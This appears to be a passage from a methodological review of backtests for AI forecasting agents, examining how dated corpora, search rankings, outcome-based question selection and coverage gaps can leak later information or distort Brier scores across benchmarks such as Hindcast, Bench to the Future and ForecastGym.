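Some subjects that newspapers cover thinly are discussed at length online. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses Reddit, where users post to topic forums called subreddits and vote on one another's contributions. Its corpus contains 220,943 posts and 18,094,365 comments from 20 subreddits, written between January 2024 and January 2026. The posts and comments come from Pushshift, an archive that distributes Reddit's public content in monthly files.

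They chose Reddit partly because these files do not change after release. They removed deleted contributions, anything with fewer than 20 words or a vote score below 5, and posts with fewer than three comments.

Every document has the exact time at which its author created it. Whenever the forecaster calls a tool, the database checks each document for

created_at < t0

and returns only those that pass. The check covers the search function and also the four tools that open a post, a comment, a thread or a user's history. This matters because a forecaster often moves from a search result to the discussion beneath it. A thread that began on 1 March may have comments from 5 March, and Hindcast hides those from a forecaster working as of 3 March. A second safeguard skips all monthly files from after t0 in searches, so a later document could get through a search only if both failed.

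The search covers only the posts, which make up about 1.2% of the documents. The forecaster reaches the comments by opening a post. It starts with six queries, reads the best results, lists the information still missing, and searches again for up to three rounds.

The questions come from Polymarket. Of 7,913 yes-or-no markets, 3,427 had resolved to a clear answer. An automated check kept those that Reddit users had discussed in enough detail, and Ye, Dineen and colleagues then chose 216 of them, 106 that resolved to yes and 110 to no. Without this balance, a forecaster could have scored well by always answering no, because 83% of the resolved markets had ended that way. Each question's as-of date is the earlier of the day before its market closed and 31 January 2026, the last day of the archive.

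Nine freely available models, all released before the questions began, each forecast every question five times without research and five times with the archive.

| Model | Brier score without archive | Brier score with archive | Correct without archive | Correct with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.261 | 0.213 | 55.8% | 64.7% |
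| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.218 | 60.1% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 | 66.1% | 60.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.281 | 0.242 | 52.9% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.297 | 0.262 | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.375 | 0.292 | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 | 58.7% | 51.2% |

The archive improved the Brier scores of eight models, all but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Ye, Dineen and colleagues think that model's long chains of reasoning left too little room for the evidence. The models are small by 2026 standards, and even with the archive, three of them did worse than a forecaster who always answers 50%.

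Llama-3.1-8B got more questions wrong with the archive, but its Brier score improved because its forecasts were less confident. The Brier score penalizes a confident error much more than one made with low confidence.

The two set-ups differ in their instructions as well as in access to the archive, although Ye, Dineen and colleagues write that only access differs. Without the archive, the model is just told to predict the probability. With it, the model first classifies the question, picks a starting probability from a suggested range, and then adjusts it in proportion to the evidence. These instructions could improve the score of an overconfident model even if Reddit contributed nothing. Running the longer instructions with an empty evidence report would show how much of the gain comes from the archive.

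The results by subject are easier to trust, because the instructions were the same for every subject. Reddit helped most with sports, awards and commodity prices, and hurt most with entertainment. Nearly all the entertainment questions were about whether a certain song would reach number one in the American charts that week. Most songs don't, and a model without research usually answered no. With the archive, it retrieved posts by fans predicting success for their favourite singer and treated those predictions as evidence.

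### Where Hindcast may still leak

For most of the 216 markets, the as-of date is the last day of the archive, and the median market closed 23 days after its as-of date. The corpus ends before the outcome, which is good protection against leakage but left the check on creation times with almost nothing to remove in the main experiment. The results are therefore evidence that a corpus that ends early is safe, but much weaker evidence that it is safe to replay a market from the middle of 2025 with seven more months of posts in the database.

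Ye, Dineen and colleagues did try earlier dates with two models, setting t0 at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each market's lifetime. The scores hardly changed, but this may be partly because the archive ends before some of those dates. For a market that opened in mid-January and closed in late February, the last three dates all fall after the archive ends, so the forecaster sees the same posts each time. The stable scores are therefore weaker evidence against a leak of the outcome, which should grow as the close approaches.

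The remaining weaknesses are inferences from the design. Nobody has measured them.

**Edited posts.** Reddit users can edit a post without changing its creation time, so Hindcast's date check shows only when a post was published, not whether its text changed later. Ye, Dineen and colleagues state that Pushshift captured the documents at the time of posting, in which case later edits would not appear. But Hindcast's filter requires at least three comments, and a new post has none. Pushshift must have either updated the comment counts later or saved the whole record later, and in the second case the text may include edits.

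A football match thread that a moderator later updates with the score would then leak the result in the same way as the overwritten match preview. In the main experiment, a typical market closed 23 days after the archive ended, so an edit would usually have to enter the archive more than three weeks after its end date to reveal the outcome. Earlier edits could still contain smaller hints. If the archive records edit times, a builder could drop every post edited after t0.

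**Votes and comments.** Filtering posts by votes cast after t0 can cause a ranking leak, even if every post was written before t0 and never edited. Suppose two users predict the result of an election a week ahead. One expects the favourite to win, the other expects an upset, and each post gets two votes. After the upset happens, people return to upvote the second post, and its score rises to 300. Hindcast's filter keeps that post and drops the other, so the forecaster sees only the prediction that came true.

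The effect is probably small, because a score of 5 is a low threshold and the search doesn't rank posts by votes. Its size also depends on when Pushshift recorded the scores. A builder can fix the comment filter by counting only comments created before t0, since each comment has a timestamp. Individual votes don't, so the safe choice is to drop the score filter or apply it to scores captured at a known time.

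The removal of deleted posts could work the same way, because people have a reason to delete their foolish predictions afterwards but not their good ones.

A market can stay open for a day or more after the result is known. If a match ends on Saturday and the market closes on Monday, the as-of date is Sunday, a day before the close, so Saturday night's posts about the score pass the check with correct creation times. Forecast-Dojo uses a two-day gap for this reason. Ye, Dineen and colleagues attribute the gains in sports and awards partly to the fact that a forecaster who finds the right thread "can read the answer back". If they mean that literally, some of the markets leaked. Only markets that closed before or just after the end of January 2026 are at risk, and rescoring without them would settle the question.

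The most serious problem seems to be that the markets were selected using their known outcomes. For each market, a language model searched the archive up to the closing date and rated how strongly the evidence supported the side that won. Each passage counted 2 points for strong support, 1 for weak support and −1 for evidence against. Only markets with an overall rating of strong stayed in the test.

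Suppose, for example, that Reddit favours the right side in 60 of 100 markets and the wrong side in the other 40. A forecaster who always gives 80% to the side Reddit favours scores 0.04 on the first group and 0.64 on the second. The average is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If the check keeps only the first group, the same forecaster scores 0.04 and appears highly accurate. An audit of the corpus would find nothing wrong, because no document contains anything from after t0.

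The real effect must be much weaker, because the best model with the archive was right 72.8% of the time and the misleading posts about pop songs passed the check. The final rating also depended on the evidence on both sides, so it may have let through some markets where Reddit posts were well informed but wrong. Still, the selection favours forecasters that read Reddit over those that don't, and the table compares these two groups.

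The selection may also favour one family of models. Qwen3-32B selected the markets and then showed the largest relative improvement, 23%. The test consists of markets where a Qwen3 model had already found the evidence convincing, which may undermine Ye, Dineen and colleagues' conclusion that the Qwen3 models get more out of the same evidence than the others. A fairer check would use a model that isn't being tested and measure only how much relevant discussion exists by t0, without using the outcome.

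Hindcast's design allows forecasts to be compared with the market's price on the as-of date, which Ye, Dineen and colleagues present as one of its main attractions. But their results tables give only the models' accuracy and Brier scores. Including the market price would let readers see whether the archive brought the models any closer to what traders already knew.

To respect users' privacy, Ye, Dineen and colleagues release document numbers and code rather than the text. Another researcher has to fetch the posts from the same monthly files, because Reddit would return the current versions, which reflect any later edits and deletions.

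## Freezing the search results as well as the pages

A forecaster reads only a tiny part of a large corpus, and the search tool determines which part. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a backtest with about 10,100 saved pages per question. A typical agent sees 50 to 300 search excerpts and reads 5 to 20 pages in full, at most about one in 500. If today's search engine picks those pages, even a perfectly dated corpus still has the ranking leak of condition 2.

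Tao and colleagues write S(Q, W) for the results that a search service returns when it runs the queries Q over the web content W. A forecaster working live at t0 sees

S(Q, W at t0)

while a tester who searches at a later time T and filters by date sees

the results in S(Q, W at T) with a date ≤ t0

An archive can restore the pages as they were at t0, but not the search service, whose results now depend on newer links, revised rules and new associations between words.

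Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020. The first result had a wrong date, which is an ordinary retrieval leak. The second was an article about how the Electoral College works. They argue that this article is relevant to the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. This is slightly overstated, because Congress had long counted the electoral votes on 6 January after a presidential election. A search engine in 2019 could have returned the same article, though it might have ranked it lower. As with their "wuhan" search, it is plausible that later events affected the ranking, but nobody can check this without the rankings from 2019.

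The leak should be largest for broad queries. Suppose one of 20 regional banks fails in May, and hundreds of later reports link to two articles from before March that had warned about it. If a forecaster in a later backtest searches for "regional bank risks" as of 1 March, those two articles may come first. A forecaster that searched for the bank by name would have found them even without the later links.

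### Does a private index escape the problem?

A builder who stores the pages can also run the search. Wang and colleagues rank the pages in their archive with BM25, a formula that gives a page points for each query word it contains and more points for rarer words. In a simple version of such a formula, the weight of a word is

ln(N / n)

where N is the number of pages in the corpus and n the number that contain the word. A word on one page in 10,000 has a weight of 9.2. If a crisis later puts it on one page in 100, the weight drops to 4.6. Even this formula would therefore carry a trace of later events if the builder counted words over the whole corpus. Wang and colleagues count only pages from before t0, which removes the trace. The same query also returns the same results in every run.

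Most of the larger news corpora use embeddings instead. *AlphaBet* (2026), a project that trains forecasting agents, builds its news corpus the same way as Forecast-Dojo and uses the same embedding model. That model's training ended a few months after the corpus begins, so it could have learned associations that didn't yet exist on the date of an April 2025 forecast.

The claim that an embedding model trained after t0 causes a ranking leak is an inference from how such models work. A model trained on text from 2022 has probably learned to place "jan 6" close to articles about Congress and elections, so a search for "jan 6" would rank 2019 articles on those subjects higher. None of the work on news corpora measures how much this changes a forecast. A builder could measure it by running the same questions over the same articles with two embedding models of similar quality, one trained before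 the as-of date and the other after the outcomes.

*A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) measures a related effect in search tools that learn from their users' earlier queries. The experiment kept the documents fixed and varied only the queries the tool had learned from. Learning from past queries improved results by 4.65 to 18.96 points, depending on the subject, the order of the queries and the type of search. Adding queries from the future improved them by another 4.11 to 9.58 points. When queries on similar subjects arrived close together, just ten future queries raised recall, the share of relevant documents found, by 0.65 to 1.36 points.

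These experiments assume that users always click on the right document, so the figures are stress-test results, not estimates for an ordinary search engine. The tasks also weren't forecasts. But the experiments show that freezing the collection isn't enough if the search tool keeps learning from its users. A private index that doesn't learn this way avoids the effect, but a commercial search engine may not.

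Paleka and colleagues recommend simple word-counting search or older embedding models, but warn that either may find worse material. In Tao and colleagues' results, one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored worse when it searched its collected evidence with BM25, a word-counting method, than when it read all of the same evidence (0.249 against 0.227). The difference was not statistically significant, and reading everything is impossible with millions of pages, but the result suggests that a builder gives up some accuracy by choosing the safest search.

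### Bench to the Future

FutureSearch designed its backtests so that searching the frozen version would feel like ordinary web search. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) pairs each question with a corpus of tens of thousands of web pages. Liptay and colleagues report that this first edition had 299 questions and that the crawler captured the pages when the questions were created.

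The agents search the pages through a tool called RetroSearch. Bosse (2025) and seven colleagues introduced it in *Deep Research Bench*, a test of web research that isn't about forecasting. FutureSearch lists what happens when an agent sends a query:

1. RetroSearch runs the query live through Serper, a service that returns Google's results.
2. It looks up each result in its own store of saved pages and in other archives.
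3. It removes every result for which it has no saved page.
4. A simple language model writes a new excerpt from the saved text.
5. The agent receives the list in the format of ordinary Google results.

Step 4 prevents leaks through Google's search excerpts. Google generates these excerpts today, so one could mention the outcome even if the saved page doesn't. FutureSearch also enforces each question's cutoff on its own servers, so an agent can't get a later document by requesting it.

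Step 1 does not prevent leakage through ranking, because Google orders the results using present-day information. Wang and colleagues point out that pages made prominent by later events can rise to the top, and that RetroSearch's developers acknowledge this. Wang and colleagues also note that the same query can return different results in different runs. Liptay and colleagues describe the research as offline and reproducible, which is accurate for the pages but not for their order.

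Step 3 may cause a second problem. Google ranks the whole web first, and RetroSearch then removes the results it hasn't stored. As later coverage of an event accumulates, more of the top results will be pages that didn't exist when the crawler ran. The agent then gets a shorter list, which contains less evidence and can reveal that later coverage exists. Forecast-Dojo avoids this telltale shortage by filtering before it ranks. A model tested a year after the freeze would therefore have fewer results than one tested in the first month, although it might also benefit from a ranking that reveals more about the outcome.

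The second edition, BTF-2, started from 1,499 questions asked in October 2025 that resolved by the end of the year. Its corpus holds about 16.2 million documents, including about 8.7 million distinct pages. Liptay and colleagues dropped 82 questions, some because the outcome was knowable before the question was asked, and others because the times of writing, crawling and resolution were inconsistent. Freezing pages separately for each question requires this kind of check, because a crawl that runs a few days late picks up news from after the as-of date.

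### Does frozen search match the live web?

Wildman and colleagues report that their backtest produced results comparable to forecasts made with the live internet on questions that were still open. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes the same check as showing that backtest rankings track live rankings. Bosse and colleagues found that, on 89 research tasks, agents using RetroSearch performed about as well as agents using the live web. That comparison is mainly evidence that the stored pages contain enough information, since a research task has no future outcome that the search ranking could reveal.

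A similar average score is weak evidence about leaks in any case, since gaps in the corpus can offset them.

Liptay and colleagues made a more detailed comparison using BTF-2. They gave four models research summaries that an earlier study had compiled from the live web, and asked them to forecast without searching further. They also had each model forecast after doing its own research in the frozen corpus. The table gives the Brier scores.

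| Model | Summaries from the live web | Own research in the frozen corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.153 | 0.131 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.156 | 0.151 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.163 | 0.165 |

(Grok's own research covers 1,300 of the 1,417 questions.)

A strong ranking leak should have helped every model that searched the frozen corpus, but three of the four scored about the same with their own research as with the summaries. Only Opus 4.6 did much better with its own research, which Liptay and colleagues attribute to its finding information that the summaries lacked. These results make a large leak unlikely, though the comparison is imperfect. A different research process produced the summaries, and a weak researcher with a helpful ranking could match a strong one without it.

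FutureSearch also enters its agent in live tournaments, where no leak is possible. When FutureSearch wrote about its method in summer 2026, the agent ranked first of 163 bots in a Metaculus tournament, and in a later standing it was second of 284. An agent that had mainly learned to exploit leaks in a backtest would not do so well on open questions. These results support using the backtest for development, but they are little help in judging whether its scores are too low by 0.01.

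### BTF-3: size and results

The number of questions in the third edition changed during 2026. In July, Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, reported 1,907 questions, of which 1,515 had yes-or-no answers and 392 asked for a number. FutureSearch gave the same figures that summer, but by early December its results page listed 2,386 questions, of which 2,015 were yes-or-no and 371 were numeric.

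The number of numeric questions fell by 21 while the total grew, so FutureSearch must have removed or reclassified some questions. Scores from July and December therefore come from different tests, even if the tests have the same name.

For numeric questions, the forecaster gives a probability distribution, and a ranked probability score extends the Brier score to it. The pooled score counts each numeric question three times. These are some of the results from the December page, for runs between June and August 2026:

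| Forecaster | Pooled | Yes-or-no | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's combination of several runs | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.128 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low effort) | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium effort) | 0.137 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.152 |

All forecasters answer the same questions, so FutureSearch compares them question by question. Opus 5's lead of 0.011 over Opus 4.8 is statistically significant, but the 0.003 gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra is not. In the summer edition, a lead of 0.010 had a margin of error of about 0.003 with 1,810 shared questions. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

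A ranking leak doesn't affect such a comparison if it helps every forecaster equally. It would help some models more than others if they searched more or ran at a different time. The questions have as-of dates in late April or May 2026. Google's index in August reflects more of what happened after those dates than its index in June, so a model tested in August could have a small advantage. For the latest group of about 600 questions, FutureSearch ran every model within the same ten days, which removes most of this difference.

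FutureSearch checked Opus 5 for leaks because its training ended in May 2026, close to the as-of dates. Every source that mattered in the model's biggest wins was older than the as-of date and available to the other models too. A sample of its search queries contained no terms that became relevant only later. These checks don't cover the order of the search results, which could have revealed later information to all the models.

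FutureSearch could measure the leak directly by rerunning a model from summer 2026 a year later with the same weights, questions and saved pages, so that only the live ranking differed. A better score would suggest that the ranking leaks information, and a worse one that the results have thinned, although the two effects could again offset each other. FutureSearch could separate them by storing the full list of results from each run.

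Users of the BTF-2 dataset can avoid live search rankings. FutureSearch released the dataset's 1,417 questions with enough written research to forecast them without the web. This lets every forecaster work from the same text, but it can't test how well they search.

### ForecastGym: saving what the search services returned

Tao and colleagues save search results while the questions are still open, which freezes the ranking as well as the text. Events on 21 September cannot affect which results a search returns on 20 September, or their order.

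The first batch opened on 14 September 2026 and ran for 14 days. Tao and colleagues screened 6,754 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. They dropped questions that would close in less than 48 hours or more than two weeks, and those that traders priced below 10% or above 90%. They used a language model to remove questions with vague rules. They selected 150 of the remaining 279, with at most one per real-world event and a range of subjects and trading volumes.

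Every two days, a language model wrote up to four queries for each open question: one to find the source that would settle it, one for the latest news, one for how often such events happen, and one for reasons the likely outcome might not happen. The program sent these queries to four search services. Serper returns Google's results, Tavily and Parallel return text selected for language models, and Exa searches its own index by meaning. If a service's results lacked one of the four kinds of information, the model could send that service up to two more queries.

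The program stored each result with its query, service and retrieval time. It stopped collecting at the question's deadline, the start of the event or the settlement, whichever came first. If a collection failed to run on time, the program marked it as missed and didn't try to reconstruct it. The batch had 131,542 search results and 614 evidence states, each of which holds the results for one question at one time.

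Once the outcomes are known, a forecaster reads the states in order and gives a probability at each one, without live search. Before the forecaster sees the states, the program hides results that show the market's price for the question and merges near-duplicates.

In the stored results, about four in five web addresses for the same question at the same time came from only one of the four search services. Two days after the first collection, 71% of the addresses were new. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 0.212 and 0.255 depending on which service's results it read, a range of 0.043, while four models reading the same results differed by only 0.027. A backtest that restores the right pages but selects them differently could therefore change a score more than switching models would, even if the selection contained no hint of the outcome.

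### Repeating the searches after the outcome

Tao and colleagues then tested whether a later search could have replaced the live captures. They took 60 settled questions, 44 of them about sports and culture. For each question, they repeated two queries from the last evidence state, first without a date limit and then with the service's own filter limiting results to pages from before that state. A language model that knew the outcome judged whether each result contained later information, and whether the leaking results for a question nearly stated the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from the filtered results and from the original captures.

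| Results | Share of results that leak | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, captured live | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, filtered by date | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered by date | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, filtered by date | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |

Without a date limit, the outcome was all but stated for 73% to 90% of the questions, so the filters helped with Tavily and Serper but not with Exa. Exa's filter removes results that Exa dates after the limit but keeps the 61% with no date. About 12% of Serper's results were still dated after the limit. Tavily attaches no dates, so nobody can check what its filter does. Parallel can only filter for pages published after a date, which is useless here.

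The live captures can't contain later information, yet the judge flagged 6 of their 60 questions (10%). Tao and colleagues give two reasons. In some cases the answer was legitimately public before the market settled, such as when a film's review score had already passed the threshold in the question. In others the judge was wrong, such as when it mistook an article about an earlier game for a report on the game in question.

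The 10% therefore roughly measures how often the judge flags a question that has no leak. If that rate is the same on the filtered results, and the true share of questions with leaks is r, the judge flags a share of r + 0.1(1 − r). Solving for r gives about 37% for Serper, 56% for Tavily and 91% for Exa. These figures are slightly lower than the uncorrected ones, but the conclusion doesn't change.

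The scores of 0.137 and 0.080 are significantly better than 0.224. They are also better than the market's 0.176 at the last state across the full batch, which no model beat using live captures. The difference between services doesn't explain this, because Gemini scored almost the same in the full batch on live captures from Exa (0.213) and Tavily (0.218). The improvement to 0.194 with Serper isn't significant. But Gemini scored 0.255 on Serper's live captures in the full batch, so comparing Serper with Tavily probably understates how much Serper's leaks helped.

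Sports made up much of the sample, and search engines reveal final scores more easily than almost any other outcome, so questions about court cases or economic policy might leak less. But Tao and colleagues repeated the searches soon after the events, when websites had had little time to update old pages, so later searches might leak more. El Lahib and colleagues' audit covered a longer period and a wider range of questions, and it supports the same conclusion.

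The test doesn't isolate the ranking leak, because pages that state a final score would improve a forecast in any order, and they probably account for most of the gain. A tester could isolate the leak more cleanly with ForecastGym's data by repeating the queries after the outcome, keeping only the addresses that the program had saved beforehand, and showing the forecaster the saved text. Any difference from forecasts made with the original captures would then come from which pages the service selected.

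Prophet Arena, another benchmark built on prediction markets, has audited date-restricted searches by comparing them with results captured in advance. According to Tao and colleagues, its developers acknowledge that the ranking leak remains and that their leak detection makes mistakes. The data they publish omit the page text, so other researchers can't replay the forecasts exactly. The audit supports recording results in advance, but it doesn't measure the ranking leak separately.

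### Screening today's results

Some builders keep the live search and have a language model screen each result for facts from after the cutoff before the forecaster sees it. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for such backtests, reports a check of 10,000 results drawn at random from those that passed its screening. A second model found such facts in 137 of them, or 1.37%. Human reviewers agreed with all 137 findings and found no leaks in 1,000 of the other results.

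Zero leaks in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so the full sample could contain about 30 more. Even then, the rate would be below 2%, far lower than the 17% to 27% in ForecastGym's filtered results, although the questions and definitions differ. Still, if each result independently has a 1.37% chance of leaking, a list of 15 has a 19% chance of containing at least one leak, though many leaked facts won't be relevant to the question.

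The screening also removes announcements of scheduled events and speculation about the future if they concern dates after the cutoff, even though both would normally be useful to a forecaster.

The reviewer can also create a new kind of ranking leak. Wang and colleagues describe Agentic Time Machine, whose filter has access to the question and the answer. The filter withheld a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. The page was legitimate, but the outcome determined whether the forecaster could see it. In this case the leak made the forecaster's task harder. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by giving their own reviewer neither the question nor the answer.

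Their reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When it rechecked 3,087 pages with more computing effort, it rejected 14 that it had first let through. But screening only removes pages from a list that a live search engine has already ordered, so the ranking leak remains in the pages that pass.

Wang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the ranking leak's size. Adding screened web search to their archive improved forecasts by roughly 0.7 points on the Brier Index, or about 0.006 on the Brier score for a forecaster at the level of their leading models. That gain includes any ranking leak, any leaks the reviewer missed and the legitimate benefit of reaching more websites. A large ranking leak is unlikely with so small a gain, unless the web results also displaced better material from the archive. However, their searches took place only a few months after the as-of date, and search rankings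 can reflect more later information after several years.

### What recording in advance costs

ForecastGym removes the ranking leak by freezing the queries as well as the results. So a forecaster can't follow up a surprising detail, look for a name that the query writer missed or read the rest of a page. To test a new way of searching, a developer has to record new questions. FutureSearch's agents can send any query, but their search results are ranked live.

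| Method | Can pages contain later text? | Can later events affect the ranking? | Does the forecaster write its own queries? | Can a builder create it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search with a date filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Web search with screening | Occasionally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RetroSearch | No, if the crawl ran by t0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Word search in Wang and colleagues' archive | No | No | Yes | Yes, for dates that the news crawl covers |
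| ForecastGym | No | No | No | No |

By these criteria, keyword search over a dated archive looks best, but it covers only news and encyclopedia articles and is cruder than Google's search.

Nobody can now record what a search service returned in 2024, so researchers have to choose the questions before the events happen. That choice limits what the backtest can measure. ForecastGym's first batch contains only questions that resolve within two weeks, so it can't measure how well a model forecasts a year ahead. With 150 questions, it also can't distinguish between similar models. Three of the four that Tao and colleagues tested were statistically tied.

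Recorded batches also can't be used to rank newer models, because Tao and colleagues rank a model only on batches that opened after its release. This rule excluded GPT-6.1 Sol from the first ranking because OpenAI released it on 29 September. They must keep recording new batches to rank future models. FutureSearch has the same limit because it must crawl the pages for each new set of questions before they resolve. Wang and colleagues can wait for a new model to appear and then choose an as-of date that suits it.

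Recording search results is cheap. Tao and colleagues paid about $130 for the 14,377 search requests in their batch, and replaying the batch requires no new searches. FutureSearch's agents do new research in every run, which costs about $1 per forecast with a leading model, or roughly $2,000 for one pass over the summer edition of BTF-3. A group that runs a live benchmark already sends queries about open questions and could store the results for little more than the price of disk space.

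## Missing evidence and the cost of reducing it

ForecastGym's stored search results and the dated archive of Wang and colleagues keep later information out, but both lack much that anyone could have read at the time. Such gaps usually worsen the score, while leaks of later information improve it, so a backtest with both gaps and leaks can produce the right score by accident.

Suppose a forecaster would have scored 0.20 by answering live. In the backtest, leaks improve its score by 0.03 and missing pages worsen it by 0.03. If the two effects simply add up, the tester sees these scores:

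| State of the backtest | Reported Brier score |
|---|---|
| Leaks and gap both present | 0.20 |
| Leaks closed, gap still present | 0.23 |
| Gap closed, leaks still present | 0.17 |
| Leaks and gap both closed | 0.20 |

Fixing only the leaks makes the score worse, so a tester may think the repair was a mistake. If the tester instead adds the missing pages but leaves the leaks, the score is 0.17, and the tester may credit the forecaster with skill it doesn't have.

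The balance also differs between forecasters. Suppose another forecaster is equally good live but reads many more pages, so it gains 0.05 from leaks and loses only 0.01 to the gap. It scores 0.16 in the backtest, so a developer would choose it for an advantage that disappears on open questions. Real models differ this much in how they research. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one full page per question and gained only 2.4 points on the Brier Index from research. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most pages and gained the most. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between pages read and improvement was 0.83.

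A tester who has also run the forecaster live can find offsetting errors by comparing the live and backtest results on each question. A leak and a gap rarely affect the same question equally, so errors that cancel out in the average still show up as large differences on individual questions.

### Comparing a forecaster with a market

Traders in a prediction market can use all public information, and sometimes private information too, while the forecaster can use only what the corpus contains. Suppose both would score 0.18 with the same information, where lower is better. If the corpus lacks evidence that would have improved the forecaster's score by 0.03, the forecaster scores 0.21 and appears to trail the market. The market still scores 0.18 because the missing pages were available to traders when they set the price.

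ForecastGym deliberately leaves out some evidence. It hides any search result that shows the market's own price, because a model could copy the number, and this removes 6.5% of all results. Tao and colleagues also ran a trading test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash saw the price. Its Brier score improved by 0.018, which left it 0.010 behind the market. The gain shows how much a single missing item can affect a score, though it doesn't prove better judgment, since a model can improve just by moving towards the price.

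Wang and colleagues compared their models with market prices on 54 questions linked to Polymarket. Without research, every model scored worse than the market. With both the archive and screened web search, the best three scored slightly better than the market. This is consistent with missing evidence explaining part of the deficit elsewhere, but the sample is small and most of the models differ from those in ForecastGym. The screened pages may also contain leaked information that traders could not have used.

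### What the models in ForecastGym missed

All the models in ForecastGym trailed the market. To find out why, Tao and colleagues examined the 111 evidence states, from 49 questions, in which the models' Brier score was more than 0.1 worse than the market's. These states make up 19% of the total and account for the entire deficit, since the models did slightly better than the market across the rest.

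For each of these states, Gemini 3.8 Flash received the outcome and identified a fact that would have improved the forecast. It then looked for that fact in four places, in this order:

1. the evidence that the forecasting models had seen
2. the results hidden because they showed the market price
3. the results from the other search services
4. later results from the same service with a date early enough to count

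By this method, missed public information explained nearly three times as much of the deficit as misreading did.

Usually, another search service had returned the missing fact, or none of the model-written queries had covered it. In other cases, the fact was in sales trackers, streaming counts or data dashboards, which the search services don't index as text. One question was whether a new album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week. Every service returned projections of 46,000 or less, but the market put the chance at 99%, and the album sold 61,000.

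Some models did misread evidence they had. One question was whether the Panama Canal would have more than 225 transits in a week. Every model had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but three still put the chance of exceeding 225 at 43% to 60%, compared with the market's 6%.

A larger archive would help with only some of these failures. It could supply facts that one search service had and another lacked, but it would not help a forecaster that never searches for the right thing. A larger archive of news would also still lack the data on a streaming dashboard.

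The factor of three is a rough figure. A judge that knows the outcome can usually find something that pointed to it, especially among the 374 distinct addresses that an average question accumulated, so the judge probably overstates how much a forecaster could have found. The order of the search has the opposite effect, because a fact that the models had seen counts as misread even if it also appeared elsewhere. The choice of states also affects the figure, because it leaves out cases where the models and the market were equally wrong, which are the ones where the necessary information probably did not exist.

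The forecasts themselves provide some independent support. Tao and colleagues split the score into calibration, which measures whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and resolution, which measures whether a forecaster gives different probabilities to questions that turn out differently. The average of the four models was as well calibrated as the market, but its resolution was about half as good. Missing facts would produce this pattern, but so could poor use of the available facts.

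On standard sports bets, which made up more than half of the states, the models came within 0.004 of the market. Nearly all of the deficit came from other subjects, including album sales, review scores and awards.

### How much the search service matters

Gemini's scores differed by up to 0.043 depending on the search service, more than the 0.027 difference between the four models when given the same search results. The choice of service mattered mainly because Serper did badly, and the other services were within 0.006 of each other. Claude Sonnet 5 was also an outlier among the models, and the other three were within 0.003 of each other.

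Tao and colleagues found that 42% of Serper's results were relevant to the question, compared with 51% to 66% for the others. They counted a result as relevant if its title and excerpt contained at least a third of the question's main words. This test is crude, but it does not depend on the outcome.

The evidence can also change how models compare. All four models scored better with Exa's results than with Tavily's, but only Sonnet 5's improvement was statistically significant, and it brought that model close to the others. Sonnet 5's weakness with Tavily therefore depended partly on the evidence, which a test using only Tavily would not have shown.

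### What happens when a builder drops thinly covered questions

A builder can reduce the effect of a coverage gap by removing questions that the corpus barely covers. Forecast-Dojo does this at the end of a longer selection, described by Ye and colleagues:

| Events left after each step | Training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| All events in the period | 13,671 | 13,920 |
| Open for at least eight days | 9,051 | 7,590 |
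| Enough trading on most days | 1,965 | 423 |
| Uncertain market price that moved enough | 1,777 | 378 |
| Enough evidence in the corpus and no sign of a leak | 1,338 | 230 |

In the last step, Ye and colleagues check evidence and leaks together. This step removed 39% of the remaining evaluation events and 25% of the training events. They don't report the two kinds of failure separately, so it's unclear how many events failed for lack of coverage.

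A language model judges the evidence only once, for a date two days before the market closes. An event can therefore pass even if newspapers ignored it until its last week, although the forecasting models must also predict it from earlier dates, when the corpus held almost nothing about it. This probably exaggerates how much forecasts improve as an event unfolds.

Dropping thinly covered questions makes the test easier for forecasters that depend on the corpus. Suppose a model scores 0.18 on 60 well-covered questions, where the market scores 0.17, and 0.26 on 40 thinly covered ones, where the market scores 0.20. The model trails by 0.03 on the full set, but by only 0.01 if the builder drops the 40 thinly covered questions. The smaller figure is correct for well-covered questions, but it is a poor guide to how the model would do on any given question from a user.

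The distortion is worse if the filter uses the outcome, as Hindcast's does when it keeps markets where Reddit supported the winning side. In ForecastGym, GPT-5.6 Terra trailed the market by 0.022 over all states, but in states where the evidence pointed towards the actual outcome, it scored 0.133 and the market 0.137. A test built only from those states would have put the model slightly ahead.

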